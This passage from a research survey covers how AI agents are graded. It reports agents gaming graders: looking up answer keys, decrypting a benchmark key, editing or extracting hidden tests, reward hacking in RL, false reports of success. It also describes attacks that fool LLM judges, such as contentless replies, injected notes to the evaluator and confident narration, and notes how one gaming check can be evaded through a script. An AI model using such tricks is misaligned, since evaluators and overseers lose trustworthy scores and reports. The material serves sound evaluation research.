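For each question, a *contract* specifies the correct answer, the places that the agent must check and the documents that are off limits. GroundEval can draft a contract by recording an agent at work, and a person then corrects the draft. The program gives one score for the answer and another for the search, then calculates

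combined score = (w₁ × answer score + w₂ × search score) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate at which the agent broke access or date limits. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.3 and 0.7 for Silence questions, because an agent can easily guess that something didn't happen. The grading is deterministic.

In the main case study, the agent had to find out whether a certain page existed on the company's internal website. It replied that the page did not exist and gave a plausible explanation, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. The agent scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, for a combined score of 0.191. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

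The judges saw only the question and the agent's reply, not the key or the log. Exact matching would have failed this answer too. The case therefore shows how much a grader needs the key, but it doesn't show that fixed checks are better than a model judge with the same information.

Checking the log matters most when the answer is right but the search was inadequate. For example, an agent might correctly report that nobody wrote a review of an incident after looking in only one of the places where a review could be. Flynt designed GroundEval to catch this, but the agent got the answer wrong in all three worked examples, so none of them shows this case.

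A fixed rule can also be debatable. One question asks whether an employee could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent answered yes because the employee had attended a meeting with both of them. The contract's answer is no because her role did not allow her to read meeting transcripts. But she could have learned about the discussion in another way, so a human grader might disagree with the contract.

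In the overall results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average answer score was lower with documents than without them, falling from 0.487 to 0.359 on Silence questions and from 0.220 to 0.063 on Counterfactual questions. The documents may have misled the agent, or the rules may have rejected reasonable answers. Comparing the verdicts with human ones could have shown which explanation is right, but Flynt did not do this.

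GroundEval excludes style, persuasiveness, creativity and other subjective qualities by design. It also cannot detect information that a developer put in the agent's instructions, because the agent never has to look it up. The draft contract leaves out checks on any system the recorded run never used, unless the reviewer adds them.

### When the verdict is the reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and a grader gives each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same verdict, as when the grader rejects even the correct ones, the model learns nothing from the question.

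If a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns 1 − a − b more on average than an incorrect one, where a is the false rejection rate and b the false acceptance rate. Wrong verdicts shrink the gap between two agents' scores by the same factor. In theory, a model trained on these verdicts learns more slowly as the factor falls, stops learning when it reaches zero, and learns to give wrong answers when it is negative.

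Some models can learn despite many random errors in the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when every verdict was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, rather than learning more slowly as the formula predicts. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

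False acceptances can do more damage than the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues used a factor of 0.3 when training models to write code. The score was 20.8 without grading errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The worst errors are false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when training used a correct grader. When the grader instead accepted wrong answers that started with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

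So random errors usually do less harm than consistent ones, but randomness alone does not explain the difference. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the verdicts on a question could be consistently wrong, but the model could not tell which questions were affected. Consistent errors do the most harm when the same trick works on many questions. But if a grader consistently rejects a certain format, the model can learn to avoid that format.

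A fixed program can have such a loophole too. Helff and colleagues used a program that checked whether a model had labeled examples correctly but not whether it had found the rule behind them. The models learned to list the labels one by one, and after about 250 training steps their real performance stopped improving while their reward kept rising.

Huang and colleagues compared rules and judges directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. One version used Math-Verify alone, and the others sent the answers it rejected to a small model judge. The table gives the best result from each run.

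| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Rules, then an existing judge | Rules, then a newly trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The first two rows are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The existing judge was general-verifier, except on DeepScaleR, where it was an unmodified DeepSeek model. Recovering correct answers that the rules had rejected added 1.9 to 3.6 points. Part of a 2-point difference could be chance, but the gain appeared on all three datasets.

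Huang and colleagues trained the judge in the last column to grade more accurately. On saved answers, its recall was 62 percent, compared with 49 percent for the DeepSeek model they built it from, and its precision was also higher. But when they used it to train a model on DeepScaleR, the judge's rewards rose sharply after about 450 rounds, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit a single bracket or a long string of nonsense, which the judge accepted.

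Accuracy on saved answers therefore does not show that a judge is safe to use as a reward, because those answers were collected before any model was trained on its rewards. xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, did not have this problem, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

The unmodified DeepSeek judge did not cause a collapse either, although Huang and colleagues could fool it with similar tricks. They suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model they were training was too weak to discover the tricks.

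## Adversarial tests and observed cases of gaming

Huang and colleagues' training run produced nonsense answers that a judge accepted. Other researchers have deliberately searched for such answers, and evaluators have found agents taking shortcuts in ordinary tests. An agent *games* a grader when it passes without doing the task as the evaluator intended.

A grader's weak point depends on what it checks. Exact match checks only the answer, so an agent can pass by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. A program check tests for a particular result, which an agent may be able to produce in an unintended way. A model judge reads text the agent wrote, which may sway the verdict.

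### Answers with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked the three benchmarks on which Ayyagari later measured flip rates. They used "null models", which give every prompt the same reply, one that a person would mark as worthless. The judge was a version of GPT-4 run at temperature zero without an answer key.

| Benchmark | Best null model | Best verified real model at the time |
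|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first questions | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Replies that only praised themselves or asked to win scored less than 1 percent on AlpacaEval. The successful replies caused the judge to misidentify what it was comparing. Zheng and colleagues developed these replies without using the benchmarks' own prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the attack.

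*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a judge the answer key often did not stop it from being fooled. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing short phrases that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge was rewarding them. They then tested ten replies with no content, including punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of questions. They gave each judge the question, the reply and the correct answer.

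| Judge | Contentless replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An exact-match program would have rejected all of these replies. The last column is the better guide to the risk, because a model in training can learn to give whichever reply works best. The judge general-verifier, which improved the results of Huang and colleagues' training runs, looks fairly safe on average but accepted one reply 87 percent of the time on competition mathematics.

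A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how often it accepted contentless replies. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and 0.90), yet it accepted more than four times as many of them.

Voting was also an unreliable defense. Zhao and colleagues asked two judges to reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

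Two other remedies worked better. Giving Qwen2.5-72B only the reply and the key, without the question, cut its acceptance rate on school mathematics problems from 87.6 percent to zero, but on more general questions only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues also trained Master-RM-7B, the judge in the last row of the table, on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as failures. It still agreed well with human graders, at a kappa of 0.90, but its low acceptance rates apply only to this kind of attack.

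### Whether newer judges still fail

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several current judges on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The instructions told every judge to ignore claims about grading inside the answers. Subramanian then inserted a note to the evaluator in the worse answer, claiming that this answer was correct. The table shows how many previously correct verdicts the note reversed.

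| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model | 77.3% |
| 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text | 0 to 49.0% |

The note even raised Haiku's accuracy, from 74.6 to 88.1 percent, perhaps because Haiku treated it as a sign of a bad answer. So the large commercial judges now mostly resist this trick, but a cheap judge may not.

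Less obvious changes still affected every judge's verdicts. Adding false citations changed about 30 percent of the verdicts from each judge that writes text, including Opus 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed 58 to 91 percent of verdicts. Two models had confirmed that nearly all of these rewrites kept the original content. The instructions put correctness first, so tone should rarely have decided the verdict.

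Subramanian did not test contentless replies, and the judges had no answer key in these tests. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) tried the contentless attack on five newer open-weight judges in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*. The attack changed no verdicts from three of the judges and at most 20 percent of verdicts from the other two. This suggests that judges have improved, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5 would do on Zhao and colleagues' test.

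Agents can also mislead a judge with their account of what they did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two agents built on the same model on 50 web tasks. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but one wrote confident reasoning designed to impress a judge. Two judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overestimated that agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points, respectively.

An agent can mislead a judge without intending to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Judges took the confident report as evidence of success. Simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best judge, for the same amount of human review.

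Training a model on a judge's verdicts can encourage it to claim that its replies are correct or meet the marking criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), 3,082 replies containing such claims averaged 0.83 out of 1. When another model regraded them with instructions not to reward the claims, the average was 0.42. The second grading also followed a stricter procedure, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

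### Rules that are easier to fool than judges

Model judges can be harder to fool than simple text-matching rules. Fujiyama and Shamim studied security-testing tools that must decide whether a simulated attack succeeded. A dishonest server could send a reply that made an attack look successful. A rule that searched the reply for certain text failed once the server's owner controlled 2 percent of the content. For eight model judges, the median share needed to cause failure was 50 percent.

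Whether a check could be fooled depended on whether the party under test could write the evidence. In the main system, nine of the 15 deterministic checks could be fooled, and all nine relied on material that the server controlled. The other six used evidence outside its control, such as a secret chosen by the tester. Fujiyama and Shamim then predicted which of 16 further checks would fail. Under their original assumptions about the adversary's powers, 13 predictions were right. They widened those assumed powers after one wrong prediction, and under the revised assumptions all 16 were right.

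The success rate of attacks fell from 97 percent to zero when the tool relied on evidence that the server could not write, but the tool then missed some real weaknesses. Switching between a rule and a model judge raised the success rate to 99 percent. The work is a preprint, and both researchers work at the company OmiCore, but their prediction also held for 99.9 percent of about 10,900 checks written by other people.

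The same reasoning applies to agents. A program that looks for the word "completed" in an agent's last message is deterministic but very easy to fool. Exact matching against a hidden key is much harder to fool, because the agent has to produce a value it did not choose. This protection lasts only while the agent can't access the key.

### What transcripts reveal

In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of the transcripts (step-by-step logs) from its earlier agent tests. CAISI divided cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent uses information it should not have had, such as a published solution. In *grader gaming*, the agent produces something that scores well without solving the intended task.

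Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known shortcuts for that benchmark and, usually, the intended solution. Each model rated suspected cases from 1 to 10 for confidence, and CAISI reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case in the table.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Shortcut | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | finding the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
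| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | reading a later version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | passing the tests without a general repair | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | causing the required effect without using the intended weakness | at least five models, on several tasks |

Cybench hides a secret string in each hacking challenge, and the agent passes by submitting it. All 14 models shown in the review tried to guess the string on at least one task, and none succeeded. Guessing failed because there were so many possible strings, but that could not prevent an agent from looking up the answer.

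CVE-Bench uses a program to grade agents. An agent must exploit a specified weakness in a server and prove it by causing a certain effect, such as making the server stop responding. The program correctly detected the effect but did not check its cause, so agents could pass by overloading the server without exploiting the weakness.

On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini's five cases were 1 percent of the tasks, so they could have raised its score by at most 1 point. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, so each is worth 6.7 points. At least three had a loophole that several models found. Exploiting it in three tasks could add 20 points to the score of an agent that couldn't otherwise pass them.

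Failed attempts at gaming were much more common than successful ones. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, for example, but the benchmark restores the original tests before grading. A failed attempt doesn't change the score, but it is a warning about what the agent might do where protection is weaker.

CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. The number of attempts varied between models and benchmarks, so the counts can't be used to rank models by how often they cheat. The counts are also uncertain because the reviewers were model judges reading text written by the agents. These judges were more reliable when they had information about the intended solution.

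CAISI counts behavior as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intention, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. For instance, its instructions for Cybench had not forbidden looking up walkthroughs. The cases therefore show that some passes did not measure the intended skill, but the models may not have been disobeying instructions. CAISI has since clarified its rules and restricted internet access.

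The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model in its analysis had tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time.

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, but CAISI describes an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks were impossible, so a model could pass only by cheating. On ordinary tasks, a more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts but also need them less often, which could explain the difference.

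### Eleven answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic originally reported a score of 86.81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup, in which several copies of the model work together. An improved detection method later flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model answered eight of the 11 correctly again, and its score fell to 86.57 percent.

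In two cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answer key, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions without success. Anthropic does not consider this a safety failure, because it had not restricted the model's search.

The correction was small partly because Anthropic gave the agent a second chance. The first two rows of the table use Anthropic's scores, and the other two show what different treatments of the same 11 answers would have produced.

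| Treatment of the 11 answers | Correct answers | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1,099 | 1,266 | 86.81% |
| Rerun the questions without the leaks | 1,096 | 1,266 | 86.57% |
| Leave the questions out | 1,088 | 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Count them as wrong | 1,088 | 1,266 | 85.94% |

For Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. The multi-agent score also fell by 0.24 points, although that setup had almost four times as many flagged answers.

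The method also flagged 11 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent answers, but only 5 were correct again when rerun without the leaks. Anthropic lowered the model's multi-agent score from 82.62 to 82.07 percent.

With 1,266 questions and a score near 87 percent, the standard error is about 0.95 points. Marking all 11 answers wrong would lower Opus 4.6's score by less than that, so nobody could detect the problem from the average. Yet none of the 11 original passes was valid evidence that the agent had found the answer by research. The eight successful reruns show only that it could do so on those questions.

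This matters whenever someone relies on a single pass, for example to claim that an agent has solved a problem that every other system failed to solve. Hard questions also give an agent the most reason to look for a shortcut. In one of the two cases that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 began to reason that its question might come from a benchmark only after hundreds of failed searches.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

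When cheating is common, the result can depend on how evaluators treat it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50 percent time horizon in three ways.

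| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success turns many failures on long tasks into passes, so the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a length far beyond the longest tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row is very wide.

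Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. This may underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Discarding the attempts favors a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

Suppose an agent honestly completes 60 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its score is 60 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. Discarding the 20 attempts that involved cheating gives 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. If the agent would have failed all 20 of those tasks without cheating, 75 percent is 15 points too high.

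The choice also affects rankings. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals in software skills.

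The intervals describe the uncertainty from a limited set of tasks and attempts once METR has chosen a rule. They do not cover this disagreement, and 270 hours lies well outside the interval for the usual rule.

### What averaging does to gaming

Gaming adds to an agent's false acceptances. If p is the agent's honest success rate, g is the share of its remaining attempts that it turns into passes by gaming, and the grader is otherwise accurate, the earlier formula for the pass rate becomes

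p + (1 − p)g.

If an agent honestly passes 50 percent of its attempts and games 1 percent of the rest, its score rises to 50.5 percent, which hardly matters for most comparisons. If it games half of the rest, its score rises to 75 percent. Adding tasks or reruns makes the 75 percent estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50.

Because g differs between agents, gaming can also reverse a ranking. An honest agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks scores 70 percent. An agent that succeeds honestly on 65 percent and passes a fifth of the rest by gaming scores 72 percent. With 10,000 independent tasks, this two-point lead would be about three standard errors, so the wrong ranking would look well supported.

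Averaging scores over models doesn't correct for gaming if the models find the same loophole, as several did on CVE-Bench. Averaging over prompts doesn't correct for it either if one trick works on most of them, which is how a null model could reach an 86.5 percent win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

Pass@k and best-run scoring magnify the effect of rare shortcuts, as they do with random false acceptances and lucky runs. Pass^k reduces their effect because a shortcut would have to work on every run, but it doesn't protect against one that always works.

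## Who needs a reproducible verdict, and the designs in use

How reproducible a verdict has to be depends on what people use it for. One flipped verdict barely changes an average over 500 tasks, but it can make an entrant lose a prize.

### Five uses

A developer who changes an agent's instructions usually runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and looks at the tasks that used to pass and now fail. This comparison requires reproducible individual verdicts. If a judge changes its verdict on the same output 5 percent of the time, about 25 of 500 verdicts would change even if both versions produced identical outputs, and the developer would look for causes that do not exist. The agent's own randomness also changes verdicts. On a task that an agent passes half the time, two runs of the same version disagree half the time. The developer therefore also needs a reproducible average over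 reruns to tell whether the new version is better.

In a prize competition, each verdict has to be reproducible, because one verdict can separate first place from second. The average matters only if the organizers want the better system to win. Suppose two systems vary as much from run to run as Nitarach's did, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and one is better by 1 point on average. The better system wins about 66 percent of the time if each runs once, and about 91 percent if the organizers average ten runs of each. Organizers may reasonably accept the extra luck of single runs, provided they state this in the rules in advance.

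When an entrant disputes a grade, only the verdict on that one saved output has to be reproducible. If a judge passes a borderline output 30 percent of the time, an entrant who can demand five regradings has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one pass. A deterministic grader gives the same verdict every time, although its rule may still be wrong, as it was for GAIA's seagull puzzle. Settling a dispute requires the saved output, the answer key, the exact version of the grader and a person with the authority to overrule it.

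Certification needs both a reliable average score and reproducible verdicts on individual tasks. A regulator compares an estimated failure rate with a limit, and a second laboratory should reach the same decision. The company may also contest single failures, and an inspector may have to examine a serious one on its own. False acceptances, where the grader passes a failed task, do the most harm here. If a system completes 299 independent tasks without a failure, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. If the grader misses half of all failures and reports none in those tasks, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 2 percent.

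Researchers who want to estimate an agent's general ability need only a reproducible average, meaning that another team with new tasks and new runs should get a similar result. Single verdicts can flip without doing much harm. For this purpose, a program that always rejects a tenth of correct answers is worse than a judge that flips 5 percent of the time, if the judge's false rejections and false acceptances cancel out.

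### What NIST asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to, issued two documents on these questions in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the first, AI 800-2, which covers language models and agents. AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run evaluations, and it describes practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST says consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge", and it asked readers which of the document's practices were already established.

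AI 800-2 is voluntary. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and appears not to have issued a final version since. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments, but Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is public and draws on the university's research on agent reliability.

The draft already has some influence abroad. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions, such as how reliable the agent is and how to design its harness. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents on these questions.

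The second document, AI 800-3, is a finished technical report on the statistics of benchmark scores, and it is not a requirement either. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators should say whether they are estimating *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, or *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

The stated uncertainty depends on whether a report estimates benchmark accuracy, which covers the test itself, or generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions. In Miller's example of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, the standard error is 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 points for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive. A developer comparing two versions on a fixed test can use benchmark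 accuracy, but generalized accuracy is better suited to claims about ability.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of AI models and the difficulty of questions. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. NIST applied the method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals than with plain averages. The method requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

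The same method separates inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. The models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions than on the fallacy problems. Reviewers can also use estimates of difficulty to find questions that may be faulty.

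In another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST invites comments until 22 February on how to measure uplift, the help a system gives people beyond what they could already do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What the EU's code asks for

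The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has more legal weight. Its safety and security chapter calls for valid and reproducible evaluations from companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Here, "reproducible" means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which is a looser standard than identical verdicts. A company can support its claim of reproducibility by giving the EU's AI Office the data, code and documentation, or by having outsiders repeat the evaluation.

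The code asks companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also asks them to report at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to supply more if the AI Office requests them, and to keep their documentation for at least ten years. Five examples help a reader understand a test but can't establish the grader's error rate. If a grader is wrong on 10 percent of outputs, five random examples have a 59 percent chance of including none of its errors.

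Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardized, up-to-date methods. Companies can show compliance by following the code, and those that do not sign have to show it by other means. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

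### Secrecy against outside checking

A regulator can demand the records behind a score, but most readers can't. They can't check a verdict without the answer key, but if the owner publishes it, agents can look up the answers. The table compares three ways to deal with this conflict.

| | What outsiders can check | What they still take on trust | Can the owner reuse the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted key holder | the published rules and scores | the key and the holder's grading | yes |
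| Commitment published in advance | once the owner opens it, that the key did not change | that entrants did not get the key early | until the owner opens it |
| Release after the test closes | every verdict, if the outputs are public too | that the key did not change and nobody had it early | no, except for practice |

NIST now acts as a trusted key holder between experts in a field and model developers, who have to trust NIST but not each other. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service that started in July 2026 and keeps its test data away from developers. Experts can contribute data and questions and learn how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. The first tasks test models that handle both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

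A company can also hold the answer key. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says that keeping the data hidden lets people trust the results, because models overfit to widely available tests. Secrecy is a good reason to believe that models have not memorized the answers, but it gives outsiders no evidence that the answers are right. The errors in FrontierMath show that a private answer key can contain many mistakes.

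A cryptographic commitment deals with a narrower worry, that the owner might change the key after seeing the results. It works in three steps:

1. Before the test opens, the owner combines the key with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The owner publishes only the fingerprint.
2. After the test closes, the owner releases the key and the random number.
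3. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again. If it matches, the key is the original one, because finding a different key with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

The random number prevents guessing. A test of ten four-option questions has only about a million possible keys, so without the random number an entrant could compute every key's fingerprint in seconds and find the match. The owner should also commit to the grading program, since a new clean-up rule can change a verdict too. If each answer has its own commitment, the owner can open one disputed answer and keep the rest secret. A commitment does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

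Of the three options, only releasing everything after the test closes lets outsiders check the whole key for errors. It suits a competition with a closing date. A permanent benchmark would need a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive if experts have to write them. A partial release costs less. If the owner of a 300-question test publishes 30 randomly chosen answers and reviewers find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 9 percent of all the answers are wrong, provided they would recognize a mistake.

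An owner could combine all three by publishing a commitment, having an independent body do the grading, and releasing the key when a new version replaces the test. Technical methods may also reduce how much the parties need to reveal. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, mentions that CAISI began working in March with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluations that keep data confidential.

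The conflict is milder if a program can calculate the right answers. In the power-grid benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues, the grader uses a physical model of the grid to calculate which double failures are most dangerous, so nobody has to write an answer key. Anyone can run and inspect the scoring in the open version of the benchmark, while a sealed version hides the answers, the grader's code and the numbers used to generate the test cases. Outsiders could check the scoring rule on open cases and would only have to trust that the sealed version applies it unchanged. So far, only the open version is public.

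### Checking a recorded pass in four ways

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin and colleagues leave a benchmark's score as it is and report beside it whether each pass deserves belief. They apply four checks:

1. **Does the grader agree with the record?** The benchmark's own grading program runs again on the saved output.
2. **Did the agent work out the answer?** The layer traces each answer value to the output of a command, to something the agent read, or to text the agent typed by hand. A value that the agent copied or made up can count as gaming even if it is correct.
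3. **Was the final report true?** If the agent claimed success but the regrading proves a failure, the claim is false.
4. **Does the result last?** The agent runs the task five times, and all the results must fall in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

The model GPT-5.5 labels some of the evidence by majority vote. It sorts the grading program's tests by importance, decides unclear cases in the second check, and judges how serious a false report was. Fixed rules then turn these labels and other evidence into verdicts.

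The main trial used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by programs. Five agents had 84 recorded passes on the 50 tasks they all repeated. Sediqin and colleagues also applied the layer to Terminal-Bench 4.0, using public runs of five agents on its 66 tasks. One pass can fail several checks, so the counts in the middle rows overlap.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
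|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed the regrading check | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the check on how the agent got the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Failed because of a false report | 7 | 12 |
| Failed the stability check | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

These numbers do not mean that agents failed to earn 77 percent of their passes on the first benchmark. About ten of the 84 failed the regrading check only because the grading program would not run outside its original setting. Others came from agents that sometimes succeed. On Terminal-Bench, the recorded run is the first of the five, so a pass is stable only if the other four runs also pass. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task would meet that condition only 66 percent of the time, even if all its passes were honest.

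Sediqin and colleagues report that when repeated runs did not reproduce a recorded pass, the average score of those runs was lower than the recorded score. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a pass is the best possible result on Terminal-Bench and any change must lower the score.

A deterministic grading program does not guarantee a reproducible record. In the regrading check, five regradings of the same saved output always gave the same verdict, but between 2 and 9 of each agent's recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam became failures when the program ran again. A difference between the original and later test environments could cause this, so a published score should come with a record of the environment as well as the code.

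Most of the rejections come from the regrading and stability checks, which do not depend on the model's judgment of a particular answer. These two checks alone reduced the passes from 84 to 34 on Agents' Last Exam and from 180 to 90 on Terminal-Bench. Sediqin and colleagues call both checks deterministic, but the regrading check still uses model votes to sort the tests.

The check for gaming relies much more on votes. People reviewed all 63 of its gaming verdicts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam and all 24 on Terminal-Bench, and agreed with every one, which is good evidence that the check rarely flags an honest run. But it misses many dishonest ones. When Sediqin and colleagues planted the correct value in runs that had looked clean, the check flagged 36 of 38 cases in which the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 in which a script had written it. An agent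 can therefore escape the check by putting a made-up value into a script and running it.

The stability check gives different results when repeated. In one set of reruns, 25 percent of Sonnet 4.6's 87 tasks changed band. In a second set, which covered 50 of the 87 tasks, 46 percent did. Five runs are too few to reliably identify which tasks an agent has mastered.

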